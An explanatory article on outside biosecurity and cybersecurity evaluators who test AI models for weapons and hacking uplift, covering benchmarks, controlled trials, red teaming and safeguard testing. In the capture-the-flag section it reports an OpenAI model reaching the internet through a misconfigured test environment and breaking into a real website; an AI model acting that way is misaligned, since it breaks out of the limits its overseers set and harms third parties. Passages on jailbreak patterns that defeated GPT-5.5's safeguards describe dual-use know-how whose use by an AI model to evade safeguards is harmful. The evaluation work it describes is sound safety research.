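# Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists who test AI models for their developers

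## What specialist evaluators do

Specialist evaluators are outside organisations with expertise in biology, weapons or hacking. They test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause mass harm, either by making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or by carrying out a serious cyberattack. They work mainly with developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable models. Much of the testing takes place before a model is released to the public and requires access that only the developer can grant. SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, had such access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026.

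Several kinds of organisation do the testing. SecureBio is a non-profit, while Irregular, which tests hacking ability, is a venture-backed company. Irregular started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and announced $80 million in new funding in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Deloitte, a consultancy, co-developed virology tasks that Anthropic used on its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to the online summary *SecureBio*. The US national laboratories are government research centres whose staff can handle classified weapons knowledge. RAND is a policy institute that works more independently of developers. In mid-2026 it examined whether an AI agent can use specialist biological tools, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

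### What the tests measure

Evaluators try to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had, such as the internet. A model that only recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the book. Suppose forty novices attempt a laboratory procedure, half with a model and the internet and half with the internet alone. If eight in the first group succeed and three in the second, the difference is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is helping to pay for a large laboratory study of whether models give non-experts uplift on expert-level biological tasks, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

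Studies with people need time and a laboratory, so most tests give the tasks to the model alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models with each other and with human experts. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Under that rule, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.78 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

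Questions like these test for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn in the lab or on the job and seldom write down, such as how to tell by looking at a cell culture that it is no longer worth keeping. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. If that is right, a model that can supply this knowledge and help with troubleshooting is more worrying than one that knows only the published literature.

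In computer security, the standard test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the "flag". OpenAI (2026) described an exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute began in July 2026, in which AI agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments to reach the final flag. Evaluators intend the computers and network that host such a test, called the evaluation environment, to be closed off from real systems. But a misconfiguration at Irregular let an OpenAI model reach the internet and break into a real website.

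### What hangs on a result

Developers want to know what a model can do because that determines what their own safety policies require. These policies usually work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025). The developer first assesses the model's capabilities. If the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the policy sets in advance, the developer must add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a released model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that block hazardous questions and answers) and monitoring what users do.

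OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human involvement. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company responded with stronger protections against harmful hacking by the model, and with tighter isolation, encryption and monitoring of its own copies of the model.

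A bad result can also delay a launch. In 2024 OpenAI promised not to release any model that crossed its "Medium" risk threshold until safeguards had brought the score back down. Governments may also get involved. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do and, at the government's request, initially limited access to a small group of trusted partners.

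A benchmark score alone can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the benchmark grades answers, while the threshold is defined by how much the model helps people in the real world. OpenAI therefore makes a judgement based on several benchmarks. It sets a mark for each one, often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and looks at how many marks the model passes. Astra passed three of the four relevant to the High threshold in biology, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but added that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion. SecureBio, one of the evaluators, also calls it "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

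### Three forms of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluation, review of the developer's methods, and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about the model. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests in areas including hacking, the model's ability to plan feasible laboratory work, and its tendency to deceive. A second method may catch what the first one missed, and if both give the same answer, that answer deserves more confidence, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. But independent evaluation requires more access, more time, and scarce specialists who know both the weapons field and how to get the best out of a model.

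Outside specialists can review a developer's methods when they could not run the test themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious actor could retrain it to the High level in biology or hacking. The test required large training runs on equipment that few organisations outside the major developers have. OpenAI did the runs itself and had outside assessors review its methods and results for several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Such a review can show that a test measures the wrong thing, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, it cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

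Expert probing relies on the judgement of people who know the field. OpenAI used it for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself. It gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The specialists made up their own biological scenarios from beginning to end and scored how useful the model's guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a novice. Their scores are opinions about uplift, and an expert may be a poor judge of where a novice would get stuck. But a panel can try out a whole plan, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

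### One engagement from start to finish

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, followed the usual order. The evaluator and developer first agree on the scope, which in this case was biological misuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. The two sides then sign a contract. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and any fee they accept does not depend on what they find.

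The developer then gives the evaluators access to the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio several successive versions of Sol, including one it described as representative of the model it meant to launch. It also provided a helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", and switched off the classifiers that would normally block hazardous queries.

The test runs had three parts. The evaluators tested the launch candidate on four benchmarks of biological knowledge, and it outscored every human expert on each of them. They also gave it longer tasks, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. Its versions recovered on average 82 per cent of the original tools' performance. Finally, SecureBio's own scientists questioned the helpful-only version by hand. They found that it gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks (work that can serve medicine or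 weapons), though a person still had to supply judgement and perspective. This manual work is modest in scale. For GPT-5.5, in April, SecureBio had three experts spend a total of about 22 hours on it.

After testing, the evaluator writes up its findings and shows the developer the report before publication. Under SecureBio's own rules, the developer may ask for the removal of confidential business information, but not of results the developer dislikes. OpenAI's contracts require its written approval before an evaluator publishes anything about an unreleased model. Both sides also withhold information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do serious harm. For example, OpenAI has developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker, and has shown them to selected outsiders but not to the public.

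The public usually first learns of the tests from the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. It contains safety results and the developer's decisions about them. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI classed all three models of that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. System cards summarize outside evaluators' work only briefly. SecureBio's tests of Astra take up four paragraphs of a very long card. Some evaluators also publish separately. SecureBio published its own summary and a full technical report on Sol, as it routinely does so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

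The evaluator has no vote on the release. For Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided.

### Measuring ability and testing safeguards

After OpenAI had released Sol to its first partners, SecureBio tested the model once more, using a mixture of harmless and high-risk biology prompts to see which ones it would refuse. Sol answered 99 per cent of the harmless prompts properly but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

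The earlier benchmarks could not have shown this because they test a model's abilities rather than its safeguards. An ability test measures what the model could do for a person who had got past every safeguard, so the evaluator wants the safeguards off. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past them, so they must be on and set up as they will be for the public. A very able model will get the same ability score whether it is well or badly guarded.

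A model's ability is hard to measure when it keeps refusing to answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and the threshold for expert performance is 80 per cent. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, apparently well below the threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true score lies somewhere between the two, so it is unclear whether Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI uses the higher number as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio prefers to leave out the refused questions, which works when there are few of them, but GPT-5.5 refused so much of one protein-design exercise that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Evaluators ask for a helpful-only model because it removes most of this difficulty.

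An ability score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, letting models process and produce ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sensibly concludes that such a score is a lower bound. A better-equipped user may still get a model to do something it failed to do in testing.

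The result of a safeguard test depends on how hard the tester, acting as an attacker, tries to defeat the safeguards. The same institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied, and they built software to apply it automatically. A tester who had only typed in blunt requests would have seen refusals and might have thought the model safe. SecureBio's experts noticed that rewording a request could weaken a refusal, but they had not systematically tested jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards). They said in their report on GPT-5.5 that they did not know whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

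## Why developers first hired outside experts, 2022 to early 2024

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. More than 50 people took part, from fields including education, law, chemistry, biological risk, computer security and nuclear risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* calls this work red teaming, in which people look for a system's flaws as an attacker would. The testers tried early versions of the model, some with few safeguards, and told the company what they found.

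The work was quick and informal. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4, and that most of those who spoke to the Financial Times earned about $100 an hour. Testers put a set of questions about weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. The comparison roughly measured uplift, but OpenAI did not say how many questions or people it involved.

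GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use or wrong in ways that would have delayed an attacker, and longer answers contained more mistakes. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone could not enable anyone to obtain a weapon, but that it could find obscure public information and explain it to someone without scientific training. The computer security experts OpenAI contracted found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

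The testers' impressions are hard to reconcile. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours on GPT-4, mostly on a version without safety training. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*. Yet she told Murgia that she had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, was more worried. He said that GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and, with added tools, had found a place to make it. OpenAI, however, reported that its testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The added tools may explain the difference, but neither White nor OpenAI gave enough detail to confirm this.

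OpenAI acknowledged that it had mostly chosen people with higher degrees or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It said this probably shaped the risks these experts saw. It also noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans.

### Anthropic hires Gryphon Scientific

In 2023 Anthropic asked Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that later became part of Deloitte, to red-team its models because it wanted a testing method it could repeat. Gryphon's chair described the work in the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate forum on AI that December.

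Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the stages of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each one at least ten times, because a language model gives different answers to the same question. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. A model that answers a question correctly only one time in ten is of limited use to a novice who cannot tell which answer is correct.

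The team then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer mistakes. He also said that if his team had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have judged the risk low.

Anthropic had published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), in July. Over six months it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, whom it did not name. The experts used a secure connection without the usual monitoring and learned how to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic said that its models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though not often in most areas, and that larger models seemed more capable. It thought that a model without safeguards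 could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone. The effect was probably small at the time, but Anthropic feared that serious risks could arrive within two or three years. Simple changes to training, together with classifiers, made harmful answers harder to get.

The comparison with the internet still rested on judgement. In the same post, Anthropic said it planned an experiment to measure how much faster people worked with a model than with a search engine. Casagrande told the senators that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison, although a small RAND study, done with Gryphon's help, had produced preliminary results.

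In a second job for Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to work out which kinds of misuse the company should train its models not to assist. The experts considered weapons and other dangers, such as disruption of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens.

### The MIT classroom exercise

Evidence from outside the companies was even more limited. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an hour-long exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots to guide them through planning a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them, mostly without refusing.

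Kevin Esvelt conceived the exercise. He and his co-authors concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as somebody credibly identified them. They wanted outside specialists to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. Esvelt was affiliated with SecureBio, which later did such evaluations for OpenAI.

The exercise had no control group that used the internet alone, and students could consult search engines on their own devices while they questioned the chatbots. Nobody can therefore tell how far three similar groups would have got without chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from the same month, treated it as an open question whether the models of the day taught such topics better than a search engine did. Soice and colleagues called their work a qualitative classroom exercise, without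 replicated prompts or detailed records, and accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

Public discussion was often less careful. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) cited a Vox article warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, checked the biological citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source models. It found that they relied on one "extremely questionable" experiment without a control group and on statements by Anthropic, whose data nobody outside the company could see. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, the forum user freedomandutility (2023) agreed that policy papers were overconfident and asked for better experiments on future models. The request was reasonable, because an experiment without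 a control group leaves the uplift unknown and does not show that it is zero.

### OpenAI's trial with Gryphon

OpenAI and Gryphon ran an experiment with a control group. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, reports on 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Among those with GPT-4, the experts used a helpful-only version and the students used the standard one.

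In a supervised session of up to five hours, each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant including all the key steps. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it, because in reality the procedure would have failed by then. Completeness meant including the tacit details needed to carry out the steps. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

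Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher for experts with access to GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI found no clear improvement in innovation, speed or perceived difficulty. None of the differences was statistically significant, so they could all have been due to chance.

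The trial had only about 25 people in each arm of each group, so it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also made many comparisons across measures, tasks and groups, which raised the chance that one would look impressive by luck. To account for this, it applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent significance level by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups, for example, would make fifty comparisons and lower the level to 0.1 per cent. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not needed the correction.

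That footnote matters because total accuracy is an obvious thing to measure, and if OpenAI had committed in advance to measuring only that, it might have announced that GPT-4 did give uplift. But the correction is meant to guard against choosing a measure after seeing the results. OpenAI argued that ordinary significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do much more harm.

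The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret. Students spent a lot of time trying to get around the standard version's safeguards, so the difference between the groups may reflect the version of the model as much as expertise. Part of the gain in completeness may come from the length of GPT-4's answers, since people don't always write down the details they find online. The trial also tested only written plans. Participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which suggested to the company that laboratory access and skill were more likely to be the real obstacles.

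Gryphon wrote the five tasks and their marking schemes, trained the participants and ran the ethics procedure for obtaining their informed consent. It also supplied the main grader, a virology PhD with more than ten years' experience of assessing threats. OpenAI provided the models, secure access to them and training material on their use, and its automated grader made a final check. Casagrande was a co-author. The trial was a joint project, and Gryphon did not reach a separate verdict on GPT-4.

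These results are all out of date. In June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level in biology, according to Fortune (2025), and in 2026 it classed every GPT-5.6 model as High.

### Expertise that developers lacked

By early 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were both building in-house teams. Anthropic had announced in July 2023 that it planned to expand its red team, and OpenAI was hiring for the team behind its Preparedness Framework. Outside experts are worth paying for only if they can do something an in-house team cannot.

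Both developers said they needed expertise, and Gryphon's work shows why. One of its staff had been a postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory studying a pandemic-capable virus, and so could recognize that a model's advice on common problems with the virus was as good as a postdoctoral researcher's. A software engineer, or even a biologist from another field, might have found the advice plausible without knowing whether it would work.

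Developers can also employ such specialists themselves. In 2025 Anthropic advertised for a biosecurity researcher to run experiments and help set thresholds of concern. Around the same time, it described its own small controlled studies of weapons-related tasks. In one, novices with its latest model did somewhat better than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The company still consulted outside biodefence experts, and the advertised job included developing evaluations with external partners. This is to be expected, because no developer can employ a specialist in every dangerous pathogen.

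Developers need outside experts less once those experts have turned their knowledge into questions and marking schemes. The developer can then test every new model without them, which Anthropic described in 2023 as an important aim. In-house staff may also be better at getting a model to show what it can do. Anthropic's biosecurity experts first had to learn how to talk to the model, and Casagrande suspected that some participants in the RAND study did badly because they were unfamiliar with language models.

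In computer security, developers have less need for outside expertise because technology companies already employ many specialists. They can also use competitions as tests. Throughout 2025, Anthropic quietly entered its Claude models in hacking contests, where the organisers had already written the challenges.

Legal restrictions are harder to overcome than a lack of skill. US nuclear secrecy rules restrict who may handle information about weapons design, so a developer cannot simply hire a weapons designer and ask for a list of questions. Anthropic noted in 2023 that national security agencies already had much of the expertise it needed, and OpenAI later described working with government bodies and national laboratories on biological risks. The restrictions are a strong reason to use outside experts on nuclear weapons, however good the developer's own team is, but a weaker one for biology,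 where much of the dangerous material is already public. OpenAI still ran criminal background checks on the participants in its trial and had them sign non-disclosure agreements.

### Secrecy and extra staff

Hiring a contractor might also keep hazardous information out of the developer's offices. If the contractor writes the questions and marks the answers, the developer needs to see only the score. The trial with Gryphon shows how carefully outsiders can handle such material. Each task concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so the answers together did not explain how to make a weapon. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones. OpenAI also limited the number of participants so that fewer people would learn anything dangerous.

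A contractor cannot keep sensitive information from the developer for long. The participants' questions to GPT-4 went through OpenAI's servers, and the company saved them for analysis. Anthropic knew enough about its own results to brief governments and other developers on the details. It argued that because red teaming produces sensitive information, a developer that brings in outsiders must choose trusted partners and have strong security. Every contractor adds people who know the information, which adds slight risk if they are biodefence specialists who already knew it and more if they are newly recruited students. A small in-house team that already holds the information, and keeps it from the rest of the company, can test a model just as safely.

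The early figures give little support to the idea that developers hired outside experts because they needed extra staff in the rush before a release. If fifty testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4, they worked 500 to 2,000 hours in all, at most about one employee's working year. Anthropic's 150 hours with experts equal roughly four weeks of full-time work for one person. Either company could have found that much labour among its own staff, but OpenAI could not have found fifty people there with such varied backgrounds.

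For a trial with human participants, OpenAI needed 100 vetted people for one session each, along with supervisors, graders and an ethics board, and it found the cost considerable. Keeping all of that in-house between trials would be wasteful. An in-house team can usually handle automated tests, which need far fewer people once written.

### Shared tests and public trust

A contractor that works for several developers can give all their models the same test. Developers can share a harmless test without a contractor by publishing it, but a test about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish. Someone has to keep it confidential, and rival developers are unlikely to trust each other to do so. Casagrande reported that Gryphon was building evaluations with several companies, and Anthropic called for new, impartial organisations to carry out national security evaluations between companies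 and governments. Outsiders still had little to compare during these years, because OpenAI withheld nearly all the details of its tasks and marking schemes and Anthropic published only general conclusions.

An in-house team's greatest disadvantage is in convincing the public of its results. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that internal testing can put organisations under pressure to "shove things under the rug". In 2025 OpenAI said, more mildly, that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation" and blind spots and help to build trust. Developers also faced political pressure. In July 2023 Anthropic and other developers made voluntary commitments at the White House that included internal and external security testing.

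Outside experts add credibility only if people can learn what they found. Some of the GPT-4 testers spoke to journalists, and not all of them defended the model. The findings from Anthropic's work with Gryphon reached the public only as summaries written by Anthropic and its contractor. The complaint in *Propaganda or Science* about data that no outsider could see therefore still applied, even though outside experts were involved.

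One goal of such testing is to "instill public confidence in the models", according to an Indian Express (2026) article about the start-ups that now do it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the newspaper that the testing was a bit like the blind leading the blind. If she is right, outside testers may reassure people more than their knowledge justifies.

It is unclear how far OpenAI and Anthropic hired outside experts in 2023 to reassure people. Both published findings that made their own models look more dangerous, which seems unlikely to reassure anyone. But Anthropic's warnings were also used as evidence for banning powerful open-source models, which compete with its own. A suspicious reader will not trust an in-house team on such questions, so the developer would still need outside experts to check the data and repeat the tests.

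## RAND and other policy institutes test models themselves, 2023 to 2026

A policy institute needs no contract with the developer to test a model that the public can use. It can choose the question, compare the models of rival companies and publish the results without a developer's approval. But it usually gets a model only when everyone else does, with the safeguards switched on.

RAND began testing models in 2023, when much of the public alarm about chatbots and bioterrorism was based on exercises without a control group, such as the one at MIT. RAND's researchers wanted to measure uplift instead of relying on anecdotes about troubling answers.

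### The red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reports the results of a study whose design they had described in an interim report in October 2023. The 45 participants, 27 researchers from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, worked in teams of three. Each team played a group planning a biological attack and had seven weeks to write its plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Participants in OpenAI's trial with Gryphon had at most five hours.

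Twelve teams took part in the main experiment, which had four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company helping an adversary prepare for a conventional war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a large language model (LLM) that RAND called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products. Ideally, each team would have a strategist, someone who knew the relevant biology, and someone used to working with language models.

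Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology would work, and the security experts judged whether the group could carry out the operation. The judges first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. The judge who had given a plan its lowest score explained why, the judge who had given it the highest score responded, and after a discussion everyone scored the plan again.

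The researchers combined the biological and operational scores into a single "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, although both plans have an ordinary average of 3. The geometric mean makes sense for an attack because a clever operation fails if the biology does not work.

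Plans written with a model's help averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. No plan came close to a 7, the lowest score that counts as satisfactory on RAND's scale.

The chat logs help explain the result. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and one team found it "hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The team that used it in the first scenario was pleased with its help but wrote the lowest-scoring of the twelve plans. The study therefore measured how much the models helped people with safeguards in place, which may be much less than they could have helped without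 them. OpenAI avoided this problem for its expert participants by giving them a helpful-only model.

Three extra teams, all with access to a model, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all fifteen. The other team, which was skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. Its score may also be too high, because only four judges scored the plan and it skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, a team's membership seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

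### What twelve teams could have detected

In *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who had earlier shared claims about the danger thought it important to publicise the negative result too. The reader also noted that the outcome depended heavily on who was in each team. RAND's published scores show that this is a serious limitation.

The four internet-only teams scored 2.99, 3.21, 3.57 and 4.32, and the eight teams with a model scored between 1.98 and 5.11. When scores vary this much, the averages of two small groups will differ even if the models have no effect. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.46 points, which is roughly the gap to expect from chance. With so few teams, a gap has to be about 2.2 times the standard error, or about 1.0 point, to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Mouton and colleagues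 also said that their sample was large enough to detect a change of about one point.

One point is a large difference on this scale. It is 28 per cent of the average internet-only score, and it separates a plan that needs "substantial revisions" from one that needs "additional effort". The data cannot rule out effects within 1.0 point of the observed difference, so the models may have made plans as much as 1.2 points worse or 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would raise an average plan from 3.5 to 4.3.

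The study could also have missed a larger effect. If the models really added one point, the measured gap would, by chance, fall short of statistical significance about half the time. The effect would need to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of teams, so four times as many teams would only halve it. For a gap of 0.22 to be significant, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.11, a quarter of its actual size, which would take about sixteen times as many teams, or nearly 200. Mouton and colleagues estimated that ten times as many would be enough, but that would still mean 120 teams and up to 28,800 hours of work.

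RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. Its data support only the weaker claim that two models with their safeguards on did not greatly improve attack plans. Elsewhere in the report, RAND was more cautious, acknowledging that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In a June 2025 RAND working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments had underestimated the danger because they assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which a model that only produces text could not give a novice. If that assumption is wrong, earlier studies are much less reassuring. Mouton and colleagues, for example, had tested only planning, and they expected the laboratory work to be harder still.

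Brent and McKelvey first studied people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, chiefly a Norwegian ultranationalist who synthesised explosives in 2011. They also reviewed past efforts to document how to construct viruses, since a procedure written down in full is no longer tacit. From these cases they listed "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, which a language model can describe. They then questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate.

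RAND published the final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, on 31 December 2025. According to its summary, models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks, but warned in the working paper that these might already be too late to help much.

The argument is strongest against the idea that tacit knowledge is an absolute barrier, because one clear exception refutes it. It is weaker as evidence of uplift. The Norwegian made explosives, not a living virus, and did so years before chatbots could have helped him. If determined people can already manage without a teacher, it is less clear what a model adds. The poliovirus conversations had no control group, and no novice tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory. Authors who can recognise a correct answer may also ask better questions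 than a novice would.

The main counter-arguments came from two reviews that were not written as replies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Hooker and co-authors, some of whom worked for the AI developer Cohere, called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature" and found no sign of an immediate risk. The day after Brent and McKelvey's working paper appeared, the research institute Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), which reviewed eight developers' biological tests. It distinguished physical skill, which people learn by doing, from other kinds of tacit knowledge. A written test cannot measure physical skill, but a model that does well on questions about practical troubleshooting should worry anyone who thinks a lack of tacit knowledge in general holds novices back.

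This distinction explains much of the disagreement. Brent and McKelvey are persuasive about know-how that nobody has bothered to write down, but less persuasive about skills that only practice can teach. Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of physical skill, because expert virologists did not rank it far above other obstacles. One of those obstacles is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed, although many people already work in one. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a biological weapon, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the danger.

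Tests with people working in a laboratory are a better way to settle the question, and a trial published in 2026 found that novices got no significant overall benefit from mid-2025 models.

Other policy institutes seem rarely to have run their own experiments. Epoch AI reviewed tests that others had done. The nearest equivalent to RAND's study came from a university. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt of MIT asked biologists who had graduate training but were unfamiliar with mirror bacteria to predict the consequences of creating them. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The biologists who used language models did slightly worse than those who did not, though the difference was not significant, and false statements by the models misled some of them. A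 foundation gift and the MIT Media Lab paid for the work. The study's funding and design were independent of the industry, but Esvelt disclosed that he had co-founded SecureBio and had worked with Anthropic on evaluations.

### From benchmarks to AI agents

RAND also tested models without human participants, which is much cheaper and allows comparisons between companies. Dev, Teague and colleagues found that leading models approached or exceeded expert performance on tests of biological knowledge (*Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2025). RAND's analyses had covered more than 30 models by June 2025, according to Ho and Berg. They pointed out that people otherwise rarely learned how one developer's model did on another developer's test, except on public benchmarks that had become too easy.

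One widely used test has 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a safe substitute for questions about weapons. Ho and Berg, who took some of their data on the test from Dev and colleagues, thought many of the questions resembled those in a science quiz. A low score would suggest that a model poses little extra risk, but a high score is hard to interpret.

RAND later examined which benchmark questions were still informative. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative. Recent models had improved mostly on the difficult tasks, which in theory are most relevant to real-world risk. A benchmark's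 average score can hide such progress because models have no room left to improve on the easy questions.

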